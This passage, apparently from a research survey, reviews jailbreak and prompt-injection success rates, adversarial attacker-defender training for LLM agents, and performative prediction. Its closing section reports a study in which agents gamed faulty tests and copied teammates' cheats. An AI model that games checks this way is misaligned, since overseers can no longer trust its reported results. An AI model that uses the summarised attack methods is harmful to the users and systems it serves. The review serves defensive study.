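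The Astra jailbreak tests relied more on unfamiliar attackers. Half the prompts in a fixed set came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. Another test used attackers that could adjust their approach over several messages and differed considerably from those in training. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models on both tests. The comparison on the fixed set is biased towards Astra, though, because OpenAI had told the attackers to write prompts that defeat past GPT models.

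The average success rate of a single attempt can also understate the risk, since an attacker may try many times. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports an independent test of an older Anthropic model by the security firm Gray Swan. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred.

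If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, a hundred attempts would succeed at least once in about 99% of cases. The lower figure of 63% suggests that attacks nearly always fail in some situations and succeed quickly in others. The single-attempt average therefore doesn't determine how often a persistent attacker will succeed. At Astra's rate of 0.21%, a hundred independent attempts would succeed at least once about 19% of the time, but the actual rate could be lower if the failures are concentrated in a few situations, or higher if the attacker learns from each attempt. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* similarly notes that a 3.8% attack success rate against GPT-5.6 lets a sizable number of attacks through over hundreds or thousands of attempts.

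In OpenAI's multi-message jailbreak test, the model succeeds only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n attempts. OpenAI reports the result for different values of n.

### Training a team of agents

The GPT-Red tests have one defender at a time. When several language-model agents work together, an attacker can mislead one agent, whose messages then mislead the rest. *AdvEvo-MARL* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained whole teams against attackers that learned alongside them.

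The attackers first learned to rewrite harmful requests from about 4,000 worked examples. Attackers and defenders then trained together. An attacker earned a reward when the team's final output was harmful. Each defender's reward depended on whether its own response and the team's output were safe, and on how well it did an ordinary task, in this case a maths problem. Safety counted for more in the first half of training, and the task counted for more in the second.

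To decide which behaviour to reinforce, the program compared each agent k with its own group G, made up of either all the attackers or all the defenders:

$$\hat A_k=r_k-\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{j\in G}r_j.$$

Here r is an agent's reward for the episode. Training makes an agent's actions more likely if its reward was above the group's average, and less likely if it was below. So if all the defenders score equally badly in an episode, they get no correction. In practice, training was steadier with the shared average than without it, and defenders were less likely to fall back on short, uninformative answers.

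The tests covered three kinds of attack. In NetSafe, one randomly chosen agent receives a malicious personality. AutoInject inserts harmful instructions into messages between agents, and UserHijack changes the user's original request. Each team had three agents, connected in a chain, in a tree where one agent summarised the work of the other two, or in a network where all three were connected to each other.

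Pan and colleagues compared their teams with untrained ones and with two other defences. In one, Challenger, each agent checks its own input before responding. In the other, Inspector, a separate guard agent reads all messages and corrects harmful ones. The table shows results for fully connected teams of Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters. Each cell lists the share of tests in which the team's final output was harmful, followed by the share of agents that behaved unsafely at any point. The figures for AutoInject and UserHijack are averages over three sets of tasks.

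| Defence | NetSafe | AutoInject | UserHijack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.7% / 43.1% | 29.9% / 50.3% | 30.8% / 52.9% |
| Challenger | 0% / 22.3% | 17.7% / 38.4% | 34.0% / 49.9% |
| Inspector | 3.0% / 17.8% | 4.9% / 31.5% | 14.3% / 39.5% |
| AdvEvo-MARL | 0% / 2.6% | 3.8% / 27.1% | 10.9% / 35.0% |

The teams trained with AdvEvo-MARL did much better than undefended ones, but their lead over teams with the guard agent, Inspector, was usually small. Across all team structures and both model sizes, the highest rate of harmful output was 42.6% without a defence, 19.1% with Inspector and 17.7% with AdvEvo-MARL. Harmful behaviour still spread inside the trained teams. In the worst case, 50.4% of agents behaved unsafely at some point, although the final output was harmful in only 6.7% of those tests. In chains with one malicious agent and the larger model, the spread was 2.7% with Inspector and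 19.1% with AdvEvo-MARL.

Pan and colleagues argue that a guard adds overhead and leaves the team defenceless if an attacker compromises it. Their three scenarios cover attacks on the working agents, their messages and the user's request, but not on the guard itself. The choice of model also mattered greatly. Fully connected teams of GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model without this training, produced harmful output in at most 1.1% of tests.

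The training had little effect on ordinary tasks. Accuracy fell by at most 3% for teams of the smaller, 3-billion-parameter model. Teams of the larger model improved on all three benchmarks (maths, science and programming), even though they had trained only on maths. These gains were only a few percentage points, and on the 60-question maths benchmark, two extra correct answers would raise a score by 3.3 points.

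Training against a learning attacker protected the teams better than training on a fixed pool of attacks, by about 12% in NetSafe but only marginally in the other two scenarios. Training the defenders together instead of separately also helped most in NetSafe. However, all the final tests used existing collections of attacks rather than a new attacker trained against the finished teams.

### When the attacker keeps learning

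*AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested a defender against the attacker that had trained with it, but the defender was a single agent, not a team. The attacker constructs a complete task, including the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tools' outputs. The defender gains one point for staying safe and another for doing the legitimate part of the task, and loses a point for each failure. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's average score over several tries.

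The method gives more weight to tasks on which the defender's scores vary. A task that the defender always fails meets the attacker's objective, but it gives the defender no successful example to learn from.

The next table shows how often attacks succeeded on three public benchmarks. All the defenders started from the same model, Qwen3-8B.

| Training | Agent-SafetyBench | AgentDojo | MCP Security Bench |
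|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 22.2% | 60.4% |
| Against a fixed attacker | 31.0% | 6.7% | 38.6% |
| AgentSafeEvo | 17.8% | 6.2% | 31.3% |

The trained agent also did better on two of three tests of ordinary ability and about the same on the third. Wang and colleagues used the final attacker to create tasks from 100 starting points kept out of training. On these tasks, training reduced the attacker's success rate from 92.6% against the original model to 49.8% against the final defender. The AgentDojo result alone therefore greatly overstates the agent's safety against this attacker. The attacker had also become more effective against models it had never trained with. Its success rate on GPT-5, for example, rose from 12.3% to 22.5%.

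*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to harmful requests in conversation. One model learns to disguise the requests and another learns to refuse them, with each kept fixed while the other trains. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the success rate of disguised requests on the WildGuardTest benchmark fell from 36.5% to 2.3%. Results were more mixed against attack methods not used in training. One method's success rate fell from 43.9% to 11.3%, but the strongest method's fell only from 75% to 54.7%. An attacker that could try ten strategies over several messages eventually succeeded for 85.4% of harmful requests, compared with 94.9% before training.

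MAGIC includes a theorem that seems to guarantee much more. Suppose the defender can always give a safe answer, such as a refusal, that earns a reward of at least zero, and that unsafe answers earn less than zero. If the defender's policy is a best response to every possible prompt, then it never gives an unsafe answer, because a safe one would earn more.

The guarantee covers every text an attacker could write, but it assumes that the defender already responds optimally to each one. Wen and colleagues say that computing an optimal policy exactly is generally intractable for language models, and their training only approximates it. The definition of "safe" is also a weakness, because the same model usually assigned the rewards in training and judged the answers in testing. A defender could therefore learn to exploit that model's mistakes without the main tests detecting it.

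Letting the attacker learn did not always reduce successful attacks. In one comparison, a defender trained against a fixed attacker let through 12.7% of harmful requests, while one trained with the full method, in which the attacker also learns, let through 19.8%. But the defender trained with the full method stayed more helpful. It answered 96.8% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, compared with 91.6% for the other defender, and it followed ordinary instructions better.

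### Attackers that lose their variety

All these methods depend on the attacker continuing to find different weaknesses. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, tends to make attacks more alike when attacker and defender train together. Two recent techniques for preventing this did not solve the problem.

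With GRPO, the attacker writes a group of attacks for the same goal, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose 4 of 16 attacks succeed, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Each success then gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If three of the successes use a fictional story and one uses a translation, stories get three times as much total reinforcement as the translation, because the reward doesn't depend on how different an attack is from the others. Stories then appear more often in the next group and produce even more of the successes.

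Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured this effect in three training runs. Each had 12 rounds, with two updates to the attacker and one to the defender per round. After each attacker update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful goals. A separate model turned each attack into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. For each goal b, Tava calculated the average distance d_b between the embeddings of different attacks and compared it with the value before training:

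$$\text{diversity retained}=\frac{\sum_b d_b(\text{now})}{\sum_b d_b(\text{before training})}.$$

In two runs, diversity first rose well above its starting level, but by the end the three attackers retained 63%, 61% and 63% of their initial diversity. Meanwhile, the share of goals for which the first attack worked on the original defender rose steadily, from 0–4% to 58–85%, so the success rate alone would not have revealed the loss of diversity. Hypothetical or fictional framing accounted for none of the untrained attackers' 20 successes, but for 63% of the 5,616 successes in the last three batches of training attacks.

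Part of the decline may reflect the attacks' greater length, since longer attacks tend to have more similar embeddings. Among attacks of similar length, the decline was smaller, between 28% and 32%. Tava also decided to end training after seeing interim results, which can make the final figures look more certain than they are. The experiment had no run with a fixed defender, so it doesn't show whether training the attacker and defender together causes the decline or whether GRPO would cause it anyway. It covers only single-message attacks.

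The loss of variety weakens claims about unseen attacks because the success rate can fall either when the defender improves or when the attacker stops using attacks that work. Suppose an attacker uses stories 90% of the time and translations 10%, and the defender blocks every story but no translations. The attacker succeeds 10% of the time. If it then stops using translations, its success rate falls to zero, although the defender has not improved. A new attacker that uses only translations would succeed every time.

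AdvEvo-MARL seems to be an exception, since Pan and colleagues report that their attackers became more diverse late in training. But they measured diversity by comparing new attacks with the original examples, not with each other, so an attacker that repeated a single style very different from the examples would also score high.

Some training methods encourage the attacker to vary its attacks. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that makes attacks stop working once the attacker has found them, so it must look for new ones. Others reward attacks that differ from earlier ones. GPT-Red's population of defenders serves the same purpose. These methods can broaden the search, but they don't show which styles of attack are still missing.

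### Whether text can have an uncertainty set

A measured success rate is an average over the attacks that one attacker happens to write. With enough independent tests, it can be very precise. If none of 1,000 attacks succeeds, for instance, the true rate for that attacker in those situations is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. Total variation distance then gives a simple bound for any other attacker:

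$$\text{new success rate}\;\le\;\text{old success rate}+TV(\text{old attacks},\text{new attacks}).$$

Two attackers who never write exactly the same text are at distance 1, even if their attacks mean almost the same thing. The bound on the new rate is then a trivial 100%.

Defining a Wasserstein ball over texts requires a measure of the distance between them. Counting changed words doesn't work well, because deleting "not" can reverse an instruction, while a complete rewrite may leave its meaning unchanged. Distances between embeddings reflect meaning better, but Tava's results show that they also depend on length. No known distance guarantees both that every dangerous text lies within a given radius of the training examples and that most texts within that radius are realistic. The sets used in robust preference optimisation avoid part of this problem because they mainly describe errors and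 shifts in recorded data, not everything an attacker might write.

One can define the set by what the attacker can control. GPT-Red's rules come close to this, since they allow any text in one tool response, within limits on format and length. Such a set is clear and realistic but far too large to search. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible texts of 300 pieces. Training and testing examine a tiny sample of the set, and there is no known way to bound a large model's behaviour on the rest.

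Randomised smoothing doesn't transfer easily either. It certifies that a decision stays the same when the input changes slightly, but an agent that reads a calendar should change its decision when a meeting's date changes, even by one character. A useful certificate would have to separate legitimate influence from manipulation, and researchers currently leave that judgement to programs or language models, which can make mistakes.

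In a team, the set of inputs to defend against also grows as agents message each other. Planted text may reach only one agent directly, but that agent can then write to the others. To protect them, a designer has to consider everything the first agent might write after reading the planted text, including messages that look like normal requests.

Limiting the agents' actions can give a guarantee without a search through texts. Suppose software outside the model blocks every message to an address the user hasn't approved. As long as the software works and files can leave only through messages, no planted text can make the agents send files to an unapproved address. This holds for all 10¹⁵⁰⁰ texts, because the proof doesn't depend on how the model responds to them. But the agents can no longer contact new people on their own, and an attacker can still misuse the remaining actions, for example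 by making an agent send false information to an approved contact.

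## Shifts that the agents cause themselves

Agents can change their own conditions by doing their work. If a navigation app sends thousands of drivers down the fastest road, that road becomes slow. If a bank charges more interest to customers it considers risky, the higher payments make them more likely to default. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a 2026 survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, uses both examples. Performative prediction is the study of models whose predictions change what they predict, and its name comes from a 2020 paper by Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt.

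### Stable and optimal models

Let θ stand for a model's parameters and 𝒟(θ) for the distribution of the data after the model goes into use. The function 𝒟 is called the distribution map. A model θ_S is stable, and a model θ_O is optimal, if

$$\theta_S\in\arg\min_{\theta}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta_S)}[\ell(z;\theta)],\qquad \theta_O\in\arg\min_{\theta}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta)}[\ell(z;\theta)].$$

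Retraining a stable model on the data it generates leaves the model unchanged. An optimal model has the lowest loss when each candidate is evaluated on the data it would generate.

The stable choice and the optimal choice can differ. Suppose a large farm grows q tonnes a year at a cost of q²/2, and the price per tonne is 12 − q/2. If the farm treats last year's price as fixed, it maximizes its expected profit by growing a number of tonnes equal to that price, and it settles at 8 tonnes, with a price of 8 and a profit of 32. Growing 6 tonnes would raise the price to 9 and the profit to 36, which is the optimum. But 6 tonnes is not stable, because a farm that treats the price of 9 as fixed will grow 9 tonnes the next year.

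Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that optimal models are usually much harder to find than stable ones. The farm can check whether 8 tonnes is stable using only the price it gets for 8 tonnes. To check whether 6 is optimal, it needs to know the price it would get for every other quantity.

### When retraining settles down

Developers often respond to a shift by retraining on the newest data, which causes another shift. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, restate the 2020 paper's condition for this process to converge. It depends on three numbers:

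- ε is the most that the data can move, in Wasserstein distance, per unit of change in the model.
- β is the most that the slope of the loss can change per unit of change in the data.
- α is the least curvature of the loss as the model's parameters vary.

Take two versions of the model that differ by δ. Their data differ by at most εδ, so the slopes of their expected losses differ by at most βεδ. With a curvature of at least α, the two retrained models then differ by at most βεδ/α. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the gap by no more than

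$$\rho=\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\alpha}.$$

If ρ is below 1, retraining converges to the same stable model from any starting point.

Without this condition, there may be no stable model. Suppose a school predicts each student's chance of graduating and gives extra help if the prediction is 50% or less. In an extreme case, everyone who gets help graduates and nobody else does. If the model predicts 0%, all students get help and graduate, so retraining raises the prediction to 100%. Help then stops, nobody graduates, and retraining returns the prediction to 0%. Farina and Perdomo give an example with this structure. They also cite data from Wisconsin schools, where the likelihood of graduating jumps at the cut-off for help.

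### Several agents in the same market

Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, extend the theory to several agents whose models jointly determine the data each of them sees. In a stable equilibrium, each agent's model is the best response to the data that all the models generate, treating the data as fixed. In a Nash equilibrium, each agent also takes into account how its own model changes the data. Narang and colleagues prove that there is exactly one stable equilibrium, and that repeated retraining converges to it, if

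$$\rho=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\frac{\beta_i\,\varepsilon_i}{\alpha}\Big)^2}<1,$$

where α now measures curvature for the game as a whole. Every agent adds a term to the sum, so the condition gets harder to meet as agents join. Zhang, Hou and Zhang (2026), in *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction*, use the same condition to derive confidence intervals for models retrained on limited data.

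For example, trading programs might predict a share's price and buy more when they expect it to be higher. Before they start, the average price is 1. Each program then adds 0.3 times its prediction to the average. All of them minimise squared error, so after each round they predict the last average they saw. Here, ρ is 0.3 times the number of programs.

| Effect of each prediction | Programs | ρ | Average price after rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Final average | Shift from the start |
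|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.30, 1.39, 1.42 | 1.43 | 0.43 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.60, 1.96, 2.18 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 0.9 | 1.90, 2.71, 3.44 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.60, 1.96, 2.18 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 | 2.20, 3.64, 5.37 | none | no limit |

If the whole price distribution moves by the same amount, the Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions equals that amount. A ball of radius 1 around the starting prices therefore covers the shift that one program causes at an effect of 0.3, but not the shift that two cause. A developer who tests the program alone would find that prices stay inside the ball, but the certificate would no longer hold once someone else ran a copy. At an effect of 0.6, the price still converges with one program but rises without limit with two.

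Robust training does not necessarily reduce the shift. Suppose the programs guard against a Wasserstein ball of radius r that measures distance by the root-mean-square movement. The worst-case squared error of a prediction x is then

$$\Big(\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}[(z-x)^2]}+r\Big)^2,$$

which is lowest when x is the mean of P. Robust programs therefore make the same predictions as ordinary ones and move the price just as far.

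### Learning that turns chaotic

Agents may never reach a stable point, even if a good one exists. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies agents that predict the same outcome and whose predictions push it in the opposite direction, as when a road predicted to be the fastest fills up and slows down. Each agent's model is a set of weights that add up to 1, which the agent adjusts gradually to reduce its error. The agents' collective influence, L, is the sum of their individual influences on the outcome. This setting has a single stable point, which also minimises the agents' total error. Under some technical conditions, the agents reach it if they learn slowly enough.

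However, Piliouras and Yu prove that with two features and any fixed learning rate shared by all agents, the process becomes chaotic once L is large enough. They call the process chaotic if there are infinitely many starting points such that the paths from any two of them keep coming arbitrarily close together and then separating again. Each new agent adds to L, so no fixed learning rate avoids chaos for every number of agents. A single agent with enough influence can also cause chaos.

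In one simulation, the stable weight on the first feature is 0.7, the learning rate is 0.05 and L is 14. Starting from 0.2, the weight moves to about 1.00, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98 and 0.47. The agents all correct the same error at once, so together they overshoot. Near the stable point, each round reverses a small deviation and makes it about 2.15 times as large. Small deviations would shrink if the learning rate were below about 0.03.

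Farina and Perdomo do not need a small ρ, because they let agents randomise over the models they have used. An agent's regret is the difference between its total loss and that of the best single model in hindsight. If each agent uses a learning method whose average regret falls to zero, a random draw from their joint history of models is approximately stable. This works for any distribution map and any number of agents, as long as losses are bounded. In the school example, a predictor that averages all past outcomes ends up close to 50%, and no fixed prediction does much better on the data that predictor generates.

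As in a coarse correlated equilibrium, no agent can gain by committing in advance to one fixed model if the data stay the same. The result can still be bad for every agent. Suppose the two trading programs with an effect of 0.6 can only predict prices from 0 to 10. Their predictions rise to 10, while the average price is 13. The predictions are stable because no permitted number is closer to 13, but they are off by 3, the largest error possible for any shared prediction in that range. If both programs predicted 0, the average price would be 1 and they would be off by only 1.

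### Centring the set on the predicted response

If the designer can estimate how the data will respond, the uncertainty set can move with the model. It then needs to cover only the error in the predicted response, not the whole shift. Similarly, the balls in a strategically robust equilibrium move with the other agents' strategies. Xue and Sun (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, start from a nominal distribution map 𝒟 and solve

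$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\tilde{\mathcal D}\in\mathcal U}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\tilde{\mathcal D}(\theta)}[\ell(z;\theta)],\qquad \mathcal U=\big\{\tilde{\mathcal D}:\;D(\tilde{\mathcal D}(\theta)\,\|\,\mathcal D(\theta))\le r\ \text{ for every }\theta\big\},$$

where D is the KL divergence. The usual certificate holds if the true map belongs to 𝒰.

In the trading example, this can reduce the radius. Suppose the designer knows that one program adds 0.3 times its prediction to the price but doesn't know about a second program. At a prediction of 2.5, the designer expects an average price of 1.75, while the true average is 2.5. A Wasserstein ball around the expected response would need a radius of 0.75, half the radius needed around the starting data. If there were three programs predicting 10 and the designer still knew about only one, the designer would expect an average of 4, which is 6 too low.

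The guarantee for a finished model requires only that the response to that model be within the radius. But the designer normally sees that response only after deploying the model. Xue and Sun suggest listing the plausible maps and choosing a radius that covers all of them, or tuning the radius on a small sample from the new conditions. The first approach protects only against maps on the list. KL sets also exclude any response that has zero probability under the nominal map, such as applicants opening a kind of account that nobody had before.

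Xue and Sun tested the method on credit-scoring data in which applicants could change three of nine features to look less risky. A larger radius made the model's loss vary less with how strongly applicants responded. The robust method could lower the worst-case loss more when the true strength of the response could be further from the assumed strength. In a related test, the ordinary method did better when the assumed response was exactly right.

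Other methods centre the set on data collected after each deployment. Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe found in *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) that the usual conditions are not enough for robust retraining to converge, because taking the worst case changes the shape of the loss. They proved convergence under stronger conditions. Jia, Wang and colleagues call those conditions unrealistic in *Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization* (2024), and prove convergence for a broad family of sets that includes Wasserstein balls. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (Wang, Wang and Johansson, 2026) also allows for an imperfect search for the worst case, which leaves the process near a stable point instead of exactly on it. The proof requires the function being searched to have a single peak,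 much as Sinha and colleagues' certificate for adversarial training does.

A ball around the latest data contains the next distribution only if retraining moves the data no further than the ball's radius. With two trading programs and an effect of 0.3, the first three rounds move the average price by 0.6, 0.36 and 0.22. A ball of radius 1 contains each new distribution if it is re-centered on the latest data after every round, but the third distribution is outside the original ball. With an effect of 0.6, the moves are 1.2, 1.44 and 1.73, so even the re-centered ball doesn't contain any of the new distributions.

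### Cheating that spreads through a team

Language-model agents on a team can also change each other's conditions without retraining, because they read each other's output. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether cheating can spread this way. The study consists of 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, with each agent counted once per round it worked.

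The agents worked on programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Their instructions were not to write code to get around the tests, and to report any task they could not complete as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer for that input. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' code from the previous round. Software marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests and as rejected otherwise.

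Only 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work. The teammates were working on the same problem, so a problem that led one agent to cheat may also have led the next to cheat. Vaid therefore ran further experiments that controlled what the record contained. Adding one accepted cheat to the record raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the main model in the study, and from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

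The 44% is probably due to a sentence in the team instructions that told agents code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. But Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted.

Rejecting a cheat only partly deterred later agents. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives agents both permission and a working method, and that rejection removes only the permission. After a teammate warned about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat in the record had no label, but 82% did if it was marked as accepted.

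Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. Every agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels. On one problem, when the honest agents gave no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments with controlled records, because agents were not randomly assigned cheating neighbours. The planted cheat did not spread on a second problem, where none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

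Similar behaviour has appeared outside these experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes fraudulent proofs spreading through the agents' shared library. In another incident, agents picked up exploits from a message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that the agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much the board influenced them. Vaid's controlled records avoid this problem because the experimenter decided which agents saw a cheat.

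Testing agents one at a time would miss most of this effect. The agents had the same weights and the same rule against cheating whether they worked alone or in teams, but a lone agent has no teammates' work to read. Giving lone agents a working cheat raised the number that cheated only from 4 to 12 out of 60. A low cheating rate among single agents can also be misleading about a large team. If 16 agents each had an independent 7% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one cheated in the first round would be 69%, and its teammates could then see the accepted cheat. Vaid recommends that evaluations let agents see other agents' graded work. Such a test still covers only the kinds of record that the evaluators think to include.
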